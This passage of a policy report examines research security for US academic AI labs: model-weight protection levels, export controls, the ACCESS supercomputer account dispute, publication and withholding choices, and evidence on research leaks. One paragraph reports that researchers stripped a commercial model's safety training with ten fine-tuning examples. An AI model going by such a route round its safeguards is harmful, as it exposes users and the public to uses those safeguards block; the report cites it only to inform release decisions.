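Limiting outbound bandwidth also makes large models slower to steal. RAND estimated that the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. A thief could copy one terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours, but would need about 93 days if the hardware let only one megabit a second leave the building. The experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. The limits would do little to protect the example lab's own model, because its 7 billion weights at 16 bits each take up only 14 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about 31 hours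 at one megabit a second.

The lab plans to release that model, so none of this matters for it. As RAND notes, guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once it is public.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible." An industry group has since begun to describe what it would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft puts every system with direct access to the weights in an isolated enclave within a single building, on a network with no outside connections. All code must be tested and signed before it runs there.

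The draft specifically includes fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), two of the main things academics want to do with a company's weights. A student who changes an experiment 20 times in an afternoon would need approval for 20 new versions of the code. The group hopes to make this level available to the leading companies by 2028 or 2029, but no campus will reach it by then. The group is also unsure whether private vetting of staff would be enough without the government's help.

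A better arrangement for the most capable models is to leave the weights with the company. The researchers could send their code to the company, which would check it, run it where the weights are stored and return the results. This would be slower, and the company would see every experiment. But the university would not have to defend a server against a foreign intelligence service, which it would almost certainly fail to do.

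### Protecting ideas as well as weights

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to the techniques used to build models. It reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a stolen set of techniques could save a competitor years. Techniques are also much harder to guard than weights, because someone can pass one on in a short conversation.

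The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the team that needs it. The third level divides research into compartments with their own confidentiality agreements and bans personal devices for AI research. At the fourth level, the organization reviews publications, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report their relationships. The fifth level bans remote work on the protected ideas and may include living quarters on site.

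An open lab cannot use the fourth level, because research would lose its fundamental research exclusion if the sponsor had the right to block papers. A university could use that level to protect a company's secret technique, but only by running the project as restricted work from the start.

Experts in the study largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones were worthwhile. Only one of the 20 workshop participants was listed as an expert in AI research, while eight worked in security engineering or leadership, so their ratings are a better guide to how ideas leak than to how much the restrictions would hinder research.

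### The dispute over ACCESS accounts

Many labs do not own enough chips, so they apply for time on shared federal machines. NSF's main program for this is ACCESS, which allocates free time on supercomputers at universities and other centers. Researchers who lead ACCESS projects must be based in the United States but have been able to add collaborators abroad.

In January 2026, the House Select Committee on China (2026) alleged that Chinese institutions on restricted-entity lists had obtained approved accounts. It named the military's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with close ties to the defense industry. The committee feared that these institutions could train models remotely on Nvidia H100 chips, which they could not buy without a licence, and asked NSF to revoke access for all Chinese entities.

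The committee's published evidence, a login page with a menu of institutions, was weaker than its allegation. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* reports that a search of the menu for "China" returned dozens of names. But such a menu lists institutions whose own login systems can confirm a user's identity, so a university can appear on it without anyone there having an account or computing time. The committee also appeared not to know which Chinese entities had been approved to use the machines, since it asked NSF for that information.

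ACCESS had already tightened its rules by then. In September, ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) required users to have an institutional email address matching their stated affiliation, but did not cancel existing allocations. A week later, ACCESS (2025) barred anyone associated with several federal lists, including the Entity List and the Section 1286 list. If ACCESS could enforce these rules, they would have excluded the institutions that worried the committee.

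ACCESS's own records suggest that enforcement was poor. The minutes of its executive committee, *2026-02-24* (2026), record that on February 19 NSF gave the program two weeks to produce a plan for checking international users. NSF wanted professors to declare these users, justify each one and attest that each was eligible. ACCESS would then verify this information, have professors recertify their users every year and send NSF a list every six months.

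At the next meeting, staff said they could disable more than 700 international users immediately. About 1,300 people who had run jobs in the past year had Gmail, Yahoo or similar addresses, according to ACCESS's *2026-03-03* (2026). These numbers show that the program could not easily identify many of its users, though neither is a count of people who broke the rules or had ties to China.

ACCESS also could not stop the computing centers from adding users on their own. "We can yell at them but we have no way to prevent them," one official said, according to the minutes. Another risk was that visiting researchers can keep a US university email address long after they leave. Some public websites also run their visitors' jobs through one shared account, and the committee left those out of the plan for the time being.

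The executive committee approved the plan on condition that ACCESS immediately removed users with personal email addresses. Professors could no longer add international collaborators directly and would have to go through a central office. The rule covers every country, so a collaborator in Toronto needs the same approval as one in Beijing, although the dispute was about Chinese military universities.

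In May the House Select Committee on China announced in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026) that NSF had found "a number of ineligible users" and closed their accounts. The announcement does not give the number of users, their institutions or what they had computed. Keiser confirmed in July that NSF had added protections but gave no more detail. The committee was right that the checks were inadequate, but it has not shown that the Chinese military trained anything on these supercomputers.

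### Other federal computing programs

The National AI Research Resource, which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024, gives US-based researchers computing time, data and models donated by agencies and companies. Its main track is for open research, while a secure track led by NIH and the Energy Department handles sensitive data. The pilot shares some machines with ACCESS, so a lab can expect similar checks on its collaborators abroad.

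The Energy Department's Genesis Mission will probably be stricter. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to combine the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. Under the order, the department must set strict cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators, vet users thoroughly and require compliance with classification and export control rules. A university group that joins has to accept the department's terms for any work that uses the platform.

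The Energy Department also defines "foreign national" more broadly than the export rules do. It generally includes anyone who is not a US citizen, even permanent residents, and requires them to get approval before using its sites and restricted computing resources. A professor who checks only the export rules could miss that a permanent resident needs this approval and may wait months for an account.

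### Dividing the example lab

Suppose the lab keeps its own training method and mid-sized model open, and accepts the company's weights on a locked server. The Defense Department then offers a follow-on project with a CUI dataset that only US persons may see. The university runs that project in its enclave, under a separate agreement.

| Resource | American professor | Chinese doctoral student | Indian postdoc | Permanent resident born in Iran |
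|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own code and model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company's weights, if EAR99 and no BIS letter applies | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees | Yes, if the company agrees | Yes |
| The defense dataset in the enclave | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ACCESS machines | In doubt while the professor holds the guest title | Yes, unless associated with a listed entity | Yes | Yes |
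| Energy Department supercomputers | Yes | Only with approval | Only with approval | Only with approval |
| Classified work at a separate laboratory | With a clearance | No | No | Not before becoming a citizen |

The ACCESS program bars users "associated with" listed entities but does not define the phrase, so the professor could lose their account over the unpaid guest title at the Chinese institute, even if they are American. The co-author at that institute cannot have an account.

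The defense project would exclude the student and the postdoc, who make up half of the four-person group and may know the training code best. Before accepting the money, the professor should work out whether the other two can run the project alone, because asking the student for help with a bug could mean showing them controlled data.

Code can move freely from the open project into the enclave, but nothing should come out until someone has checked that the sponsor allows it. The two projects also need separate meetings and storage. Before the restricted work starts, the lab should save a dated copy of its open code and notes. If the permanent resident later improves the open method, the university can use that copy to show which ideas the lab already had and which may have come from the enclave.

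The student's dissertation should use only the open project, so that the student can finish even without the company's weights.

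## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

A lab that has kept its project open may publish everything it finds, and usually should. But some results would help attackers as much as other researchers, so the lab may want to withhold part of the work. Any part it withholds can lose the fundamental research exclusion.

| Choice | What it protects | What outsiders can check | Status under the EAR |
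|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Nothing | Everything | Outside |
| Publish the finding, keep the code or weights | The working tool, until someone rebuilds it | The argument, and the result if they can afford to repeat the work | Paper outside; whatever the lab keeps is subject |
| Release in stages | Time to fix a weakness or warn people | Everything, but later | Outside while the lab still plans to release it, on the better reading |
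| Give vetted researchers access | The tool, if every recipient guards it | Whatever the vetted researchers report | Subject |
| Withhold | The result, until it leaks or someone else finds it | Nothing | Subject |

### How the choices work in practice

Full publication works best when people can act on the result at once. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which affected no system in use. The attack made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, and HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme from the US standards competition the day after publication, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

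Withholding code makes some results much harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code for a complete attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. Results like Anthropic's faster attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, are harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem captures the right claim. A new AI training method is even harder to verify, because its savings can depend on dozens of settings that a paper leaves out.

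Safety training offers very little protection once a model's weights are released. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used the company's fine-tuning service, so a lab that gives vetted users access to a model should think hard before letting them fine-tune it.

Companies already stage their releases. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

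A short delay can also give experts time to prepare an assessment. Anthropic gave outside cryptographers four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption standards, two weeks before publishing them on November 30, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. A review group announced on the day of publication that the work did not break those standards in practice.

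Even two weeks was long enough for rumors to start. By the weekend before publication, people were speculating that AI had broken RSA-2048, a common encryption method that the papers did not address. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wished that everyone had waited for the disclosure. A lab that plans a delay should expect word to get out and have a short, accurate statement ready.

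Vetted access suits organizations with the staff to run it. According to ITWeb, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave around 200 organizations access to a restricted model and found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. A professor with three researchers cannot vet 200 organizations and would probably give access to people they already know, which would leave out the critics most likely to find a mistake.

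### When a lab withholds a result for safety

Suppose a lab discovers a cheap way to strip the safeguards from any open model, and the professor withholds it because publishing it would do more harm than good. Under the note on restricted results in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), which is still current, that decision makes the technique subject to the EAR. Explaining it to a Chinese student in the same office is then a deemed export, even though the professor could have explained it to anyone in the world before the decision.

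This changes little for most AI work, because the technique would probably be EAR99 and the student could keep working on it without a licence. The lab should record what it is withholding, when it decided to, how the export control office classified the material and who has access. A co-author abroad is a harder case, because if their institute is on the Entity List, the lab may need a licence to send even EAR99 material there. The institute could have downloaded the same material if the lab had published it.

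The consequences are much greater for listed technology. Suppose a chip group trains a model that works out production steps for gate-all-around transistors. While the group intends to publish, its Chinese student can run half the experiments. If the group then withholds those steps because they would be too useful to a foreign military, they become listed technology, and the student needs a licence that BIS will presumably refuse. The earlier sharing is not a violation, because the exclusion applied at the time. But colleagues could not show the student the next result, even if the student had made the original discovery.

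The cautious group therefore has more legal duties than one that posts everything online. This is because the exclusion is meant to protect open science, and there is little point in licensing access to something anyone can read. But the extra duties also give a researcher with a dangerous result a reason to publish it. BIS could reduce that incentive by letting people already on a project keep their access when a lab withholds something for safety. Its September 2024 rule gave existing staff similar protection.

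A lab that delays publication is better read as still intending to publish if it sets its own release date and nobody else can prevent publication. A promise to release the work "when it is safe" is weaker evidence of that intent, because that may never happen. The lab should record a release date and either keep to it or make a new decision.

The professor can also decide later to publish. Under guidance for researchers in the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question." That guidance is no longer in the regulations, but the current provision on published information has much the same effect, apart from its exceptions for encryption and firearms. This option helps only if no sponsor imposed the restriction.

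### What the government can do about unclassified results

No agency has a general power to stop a university from publishing unclassified research. Each of the government's tools has limits.

Under the 2009 executive order on **classification**, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order also forbids agencies to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The government therefore normally cannot classify a professor's work on a foundation grant, though a separate, stricter statute covers nuclear weapons information. A federal grantee who thinks a result needs classification must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide.

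Contract terms bind a university only if it accepted them. An agency that funded an open project cannot add a veto over papers partway through unless the university agrees, though the agency can decline to renew the grant.

**Secrecy orders** apply to patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The applicant can seek compensation for losses the order causes. Violating the order can bring two years in prison.

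A lab that never applies for a patent cannot receive such an order. But universities often file just before a paper appears, because they would lose patent rights in many other countries if they published first. A shorter gap between filing and publication leaves less time for an order to stop the paper.

Officials can also ask a professor to hold back a result. The request has no legal force, but a professor who promises to wait for an agency's approval, even informally, may lose the fundamental research exclusion for that result. A result held back under such a promise can also be the subject of an is-informed letter, which notifies the recipient that an export license is required, like the ones Anthropic received in June. Letting an agency read a draft does not count as accepting a restriction if the professor remains free to ignore its comments.

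### The cryptographers and the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, tried several of these tools on academics in the late 1970s. Until then it had faced little competition from university research. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at its coming conferences might break the arms export rules. The agency said Meyer had acted alone.

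Stanford's lawyers told Professor Martin Hellman that the university would defend him but might not be able to defend students. So Hellman presented the work of two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, at a symposium that October while they stood beside him, and the government prosecuted no one.

In 1978 the patent office issued a secrecy order to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It issued another to a group of private inventors for a voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew both within months. In May of that year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the arms rules were unconstitutional in requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing cryptographic ideas.

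The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement. A study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary system in 1981. Authors would send their manuscripts to the agency, which could suggest changes, but they could still publish if the agency objected. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many cryptographers cooperated anyway, and the agency seldom asked for changes.

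The arrangement suited a small field in which one agency had most of the expertise, but it could not keep a paper secret if someone wanted to release it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle, who by then worked for the company. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

Secrecy inside organizations had mixed results. British government mathematicians had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, by 1974. They kept the ideas secret, but American academics published them independently within about three years. IBM researchers discovered a powerful code-breaking technique in 1974 and, after talks with the NSA, kept it quiet on request. Academics did not publish it for roughly 16 years, perhaps because few people outside were looking.

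### The request to pause research in 2026

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The agency made the request before the November rumors began and wanted the companies to do such work only through tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with it, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

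*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

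In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

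Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and MIT professor, supports careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), especially when people need time to protect systems already in use. She also welcomes closer work with security agencies. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

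Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. This makes the British precedent look more relevant than IBM's, since others are clearly searching in the same places. It does not address the officials' worry about theft, because a thief would get the result sooner and without paying for the search.

Her argument is also stronger for cryptography than for some AI research. Engineers can replace a weak cipher, and the standards agency has already approved replacements. The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. But if a lab finds a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, defenders have no comparable fix, even with early warning.

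### Whether AI research needs a middle category

VandeHei described the NSA's checks on unreleased models as something like "a secret regulatory regime," under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Such a regime is an argument for an official category between open and classified. If the government will ask researchers to hold things back anyway, a public rule could give them a definition, a deadline and someone to appeal to. It would also give agencies an option besides classifying a project, which would exclude most students, and leaving it open. Corson's panel proposed its "gray area" for much the same reason in 1982.

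A further argument is that controls on chips cannot catch most new ideas. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations, for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how governments could verify an international halt to superintelligence development. His 28 candidate methods include registering research plans in advance and reviewing papers before publication.

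The same finding is a problem for a purely American rule, because Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. A review system would slow the universities that obeyed it and miss a secret project elsewhere. He also leaves open which research to restrict, which is the hardest part because a method that makes training cheaper works equally well for models that translate poetry and models that plan cyberattacks.

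Aiken and colleagues warn that compliance costs may lead institutions to abandon whole areas of research. They quote a 2019 report by JASON, which found that the benefits of openness and foreign talent weighed against restricting access to areas of fundamental research. JASON was mainly considering hidden foreign ties. Rules that require researchers to disclose those ties can address that problem, but not the risk from a result that would be dangerous no matter who had it.

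A mandatory category would also disrupt labs, perhaps unintentionally, because research whose publication the government could block would lose the fundamental research exclusion. Unless Congress or BIS wrote an exemption, a rule meant to delay a few papers could force labs to remove foreign students from projects.

Reviewing AI research when someone tests it at scale would be more practical, because far fewer organizations can run large tests than can write papers. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A university paper therefore often describes only a possible advance until a company tests it.

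For universities, a voluntary system like the one from 1981 is the better option. An office with AI expertise could read drafts that worry their authors, reply within 30 days and give its reasons. Most researchers who find something alarming want advice, and they currently have no obvious place to get it without risking their project's legal status. The office would have no power to block publication, so it would not stop a professor determined to publish. The government could still classify the rare federally funded result that clearly needed to be classified.

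### The example lab's training method

Suppose the example lab's method trains the mid-sized model to the same standard with 20 percent less computing. If the saving held at the largest scale, a company could finish a 90-day training run in 72 days. That is valuable, but at the pace of algorithmic progress in RAND's July report, the field cuts the computing it needs by 20 percent in about two and a half months, so withholding the method would delay a competitor only briefly. It would also prevent the Chinese student from making their dissertation public.

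The lab should publish the method, its code and the main model's weights. If the university wants a patent, it can file the application and post the paper the same week.

In the last round of tests, the lab finds that a version of the model with extra training on software can write working attacks on a popular web server. The lab reports the flaws to the server's developers, schedules publication of the details for 60 days later, and decides never to release that version.

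The 60-day delay should not affect the exclusion, because the lab set the date itself. The withheld version is subject to the EAR, and the export control office cannot assume that it is EAR99, because the control list covers some software for creating or delivering tools that break into computers. Until the office classifies it, only the professor and the permanent resident should work with the code behind it. The lab could also delete that version once it has finished checking the flaws, which would remove any need for a license and the risk of theft.

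If a Defense Department program officer then calls and asks the lab to hold the main paper, the professor should ask for the reasons in writing and bring in the university before answering. If the lab itself decides that a concern is sound, it can take another two weeks to address it, but it should not promise to wait for the officer's approval.

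## Evidence on leaks and on what the rules catch

Nobody knows how much valuable research leaves US universities improperly. Estimates vary widely, partly because people use "leak" for four different things: theft of research, a professor hiding a foreign job and taking research there, American and Chinese scientists lawfully writing a paper together, and a foreign engineer reading a published paper.

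| How research leaves | Does it break a rule? | Public evidence of scale | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes | Individual cases | Limits on access; criminal law |
| Undisclosed foreign ties | Yes, usually a grant condition | Allegations to NIH about 721 scientists since 2017 | Disclosure forms and agency checks |
| Joint work with military-linked institutions | Only if an award's terms, export controls or sanctions forbid it | Thousands of joint papers | The Defense Department's 2026 funding ban; NSF's planned one |
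| Reading published papers | No | None | None, by design |

A lot of know-how also leaves lawfully in people's heads, as it would if the Chinese student in the example lab graduated and took a job in Shanghai.

### What JASON found

NSF has asked the JASON advisers to study research security more than once. In 2019 it asked them to assess the value and risks of openness, and whether some areas of fundamental research needed controls. JASON heard from intelligence and law enforcement officials and saw classified evidence.

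JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) divides improper foreign influence into reward, deception, coercion and theft. A reward might be a salary or a second laboratory abroad, which is harmless unless it comes with a duty to hide it or to pass on other people's work. Deception was the most widespread, and mostly meant leaving information out of applications and forms. Coercion could mean threatening to stop a student's scholarship unless the student reports on the lab.

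JASON concluded that all four happened and that the situation seemed to be getting worse, but it could not tell how often they happened. Agencies and universities audited only occasionally and usually found false information through tips. One of the few figures JASON could cite came from a co-authorship study that identified 188 scholars in the United States with undisclosed ties to foreign military institutions.

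Some members of JASON had seen foreign scholars in their own groups pass on sensitive information. But JASON thought officials had also mistaken some ordinary academic sharing for theft, such as a professor helping a former postdoc set up a lab in another country. Any official count of thefts is therefore hard to interpret without the details of each case.

JASON opposed limits on whole areas of research and recommended treating a failure to disclose foreign ties as seriously as faked data. That recommendation addresses concealment, which accounted for most of the problems JASON could identify, but it does much less to stop someone from copying a file.

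After the CHIPS and Science Act, NSF asked how to identify sensitive research and whether the rules for controlled unclassified information could protect it. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) recommends judging individual projects instead of listing sensitive fields, because projects in the same field can carry very different risks. For example, machine learning might include both a proof about why a training method converges and a system for steering drone swarms. The report recommends that NSF consider how close a project is to a working application and whether success would affect national security directly and predictably.

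In its 2024 questions, NSF did not ask how much research was leaking. The advice is sensible even without that number, but an agency cannot weigh a control's burdens against its benefits without knowing how large the loss is.

### Joint papers with Chinese defense laboratories

The Center for Research Security & Integrity, a nonprofit that advocates tighter rules, has published one of the most detailed counts of joint US-Chinese defense laboratory research. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) found 1,793 papers from January 2019 to July 2025 with at least one author at a US institution and one at a Chinese national defense laboratory. The papers involved 45 of these laboratories. About 17 percent of the papers (313) credited money from NSF, NIH or the Defense or Energy departments.

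The study covers AI, but most of the activity was in other fields. Four laboratories account for 37 percent of the papers. Three work on metals and other materials, with uses in aircraft and hypersonic weapons, and the fourth does computational physics inside China's nuclear weapons complex.

The study's best-known figure is $943.5 million in federal research funding. The researchers took the grant numbers listed in the papers' acknowledgments, looked up each grant in a federal spending database and added the amounts. The total therefore includes the full value of each grant, even if only a small part of it paid for the joint paper.

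Suppose a $20 million NSF center produces 400 papers, and one of them has a co-author at a Chinese defense laboratory. This method adds the full $20 million to the total, although an equal share for that paper would be $50,000.

The difference matters because NSF supplied nearly 72 percent of the total, and many of its awards funded large centers shared by several universities. Others funded national computing platforms such as ACCESS, so a paper can add a very large award to the total because its authors used some supercomputer time. The average for all 313 papers is about $3 million.

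Stoff and colleagues saw this problem with the Energy Department's contracts for running its laboratories, and left out $247 billion of them because including that money would have been misleading. The same objection applies to the NSF centers, though on a much smaller scale.

They also warn that their total is too low, because some authors do not name their funders and some grants had no public data. It is too low as a sum of every grant connected to such a paper, but it is probably far too high as an estimate of what taxpayers spent on the joint work. Bloomberg Government's headline, *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026), encourages readers to take it as an estimate of that spending.

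The count also depends on which laboratories are included. The largest contributor, a powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University, appears on 285 of the papers and 80 of the 313 that acknowledge federal funding. China does not publicly call it a defense laboratory. The researchers included it partly because an earlier version of its website described supplying materials for "strategic weapons" and air force leaders had visited it. Their inference is reasonable, but it affects about a quarter of the federally funded papers.

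Co-authorship proves contact but does not show who learned what, or whether anyone passed on anything beyond the published paper. The researchers call it a crude measure, suspect that many of the collaborations were informal, and do not accuse any US institution of breaking the law.

Contact with a weapons laboratory is still a legitimate worry. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had the most joint papers, mostly because one senior professor had worked with a group at Central South University since before 2010. Such a long partnership gives each side many chances to pick up the other's unpublished know-how. The researchers also found American work on car radar done with Chinese partners who were studying how to deceive and jam radar.

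Universities could have identified many of these partners by checking a public database of China's defense universities, which an Australian think tank has run since 2019. The database does not cover every laboratory, though, and only two of the 45 laboratories used "defense" in any English name the researchers found. A professor who checked only the English name on a draft would usually have missed the connection.

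The researchers expected the government's warnings and new research security offices to reduce the number of joint papers by 2024. They found only a modest drop and concluded that federal policy had failed. That conclusion goes too far, because most of the rules in force during those years required people to disclose collaborations or learn about their risks but did not forbid them. Papers also appear long after the work begins. The study is good evidence that warnings and disclosure alone do little to end these partnerships, but its data stop before the 2026 funding bans and cannot show whether those work.

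### The House investigations

Republican-led House committees have published several similar counts. In 2024 they identified about 9,000 joint papers that had Defense Department or intelligence funding and co-authors tied to China's defense and security apparatus, according to Fox News. A 2025 report found 1,400 papers with Chinese partners in two years of Pentagon-funded research. More than half involved organizations linked to China's defense research and industry, and the grants behind all 1,400 were worth over $2.5 billion, Arab News reported.

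A third investigation, the House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach* (December 2025), examined the Energy Department. About half the papers it listed had Chinese authors at military or industrial organizations, according to FDD (2025), a think tank that favors tighter controls. *Containment Breach* also criticizes the department for not setting up its research security office until 2023, years after evidence of the problem became public.

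The committees' criticism of policy was stronger than their dollar totals. The House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* pointed out that the Defense Department could designate a firm as a Chinese military company and still fund fundamental research with it. The department ended this inconsistency in 2026.

Other counts use narrower definitions and give much smaller numbers. Parallax Advanced Research, a research institute, estimated that at least $48 million in Pentagon money had benefited China's military, according to The Washington Times (2025). GAO, Congress's auditor, counted only federal research money paid directly to Chinese organizations and found $28.9 million over seven years, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Funding to China for Collaborative Research*.

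| Count | What it adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| House committees, 2025 | Defense grants credited in 1,400 papers with Chinese partners | Over $2.5 billion |
| Stoff and colleagues, 2026 | Research grants credited in papers with Chinese defense laboratories | $943.5 million |
| Parallax, 2025 | Pentagon money that benefited China's military | At least $48 million |
| GAO, fiscal years 2015 to 2021 | Federal research money paid directly to Chinese organizations | $28.9 million |

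None of these totals measures the value of stolen research. Even the direct payments are hard to trace because, as GAO found in January 2024, federal databases lack common identifiers for organizations. According to GovCIO's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*, NIH now gives foreign partners their own linked awards instead of letting US universities pass money on to them. This should make NIH's own funding easier to trace.

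The House Select Committee on China counted eight universities that closed joint institutes in China after one of its reports. Berkeley told lawmakers that it had begun giving up its ownership of a Shenzhen institute it shared with Tsinghua University, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *'Lack of Legal Guardrails'*. A university may close an institute because it has become a political liability, so the closures are not evidence of what the institutes had leaked.

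In March 2026 Representative Moolenaar turned his attention to universities that NSF pays to help others with research security. FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026) describes his allegation that University of Washington scholars had published numerous papers, some on AI, with scientists in the Chinese military. Universities that give security advice should check their own partners first. But the allegation concerns published papers, so it is about a poor choice of partners and does not show that anyone stole AI research.

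### What enforcement has caught

NSF's totals are small for an agency that spends billions of dollars a year. Besides the 72 suspended and 20 terminated awards, Keiser reported 17 governmentwide suspensions and 16 debarments or voluntary exclusions, which bar people from all federal funding. NSF says it has recovered, redirected or protected more than $20 million, about 0.25% of its budget for 2019 alone.

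*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists between 2017 and June 12, 2026, and had contacted institutions in 273 cases, or 38 percent. Six months earlier, Valdez and colleagues had counted 691 scientists and 271 contacts, so NIH received allegations about 30 more scientists but contacted institutions in only two more cases. The recent allegations may have been weaker, or NIH may not have finished reviewing them.

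Cases at NIH peaked in 2019, during the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. GAO analyzed 657 allegations for its January 2026 report, *Agencies Should Assess Safeguards Against Discrimination*, and 570 of them (87 percent) involved China.

GAO's examples of a "serious violation" are undisclosed grants, talent awards and conflicts of interest, so NIH's figures mainly record what people left off their forms. A professor might have hidden a second laboratory to pass on stolen work or only to collect a second salary, and the totals do not separate these cases.

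Checking forms against public records can reveal an omission, but it won't reveal that a researcher copied unpublished code onto a drive. The rules probably work best against careless people and worst against professional spies, who would avoid listing a secret appointment in a journal article.

GAO's report examines fairness and does not test whether the safeguards stop leaks. It covered five agencies that supply over 94 percent of federal research money spent at outside institutions. None had checked whether its safeguards against discrimination worked. The Defense and Energy departments had not fully documented how they handle violations, and NASA and NSF had not fully documented how they reduce risks that researchers disclose. NSF officials said they were doing this case by case.

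Asian researchers made up most of the NIH cases, but GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation. This is some evidence that NIH treated groups evenly once it opened a case, but it cannot show whether NIH received or looked for allegations evenly. The other four agencies had no usable data. GAO asked all five to assess their processes, but the Energy Department disagreed, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination.

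### Where AI secrets have leaked

The best-documented thefts of AI technology happened at companies. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to run its AI data centers.

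Other cases involved self-driving cars. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from its car project. Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking a Google file before founding a start-up that Uber bought, so the rival that stands to gain can also be American.

No comparable conviction for stealing AI research from a US university appears to be public. The Roth case involved plasma controls for drones, and the Stanford and Ohio State settlements were about disclosure.

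This difference is partly real, because a university lab seldom has anything like the system Ding copied, which took a large company years to build and works only at enormous scale. But the law also makes company losses easier to see. A trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A lab that plans to publish its training method next month usually has no trade secret in that method.

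Companies also monitor their networks, and they have lawyers and a financial reason to report theft to the police. A professor whose unpublished idea turns up in someone else's paper may never learn how it got there. The record therefore supports guarding company weights and infrastructure first, but it is little evidence of how much know-how leaves academic AI labs.

The university rules would not have prevented Ding's theft. Grant disclosure rules did not cover Google's internal projects, and an export licence would have determined only whether Ding could see the files. Once allowed to see them, Ding could still have copied them. Access logs and limits on copying are more useful against an insider who already has permission to see the files. A university that accepts a company's model weights needs those controls more than it needs more disclosure requirements.

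### What comes in and what goes out

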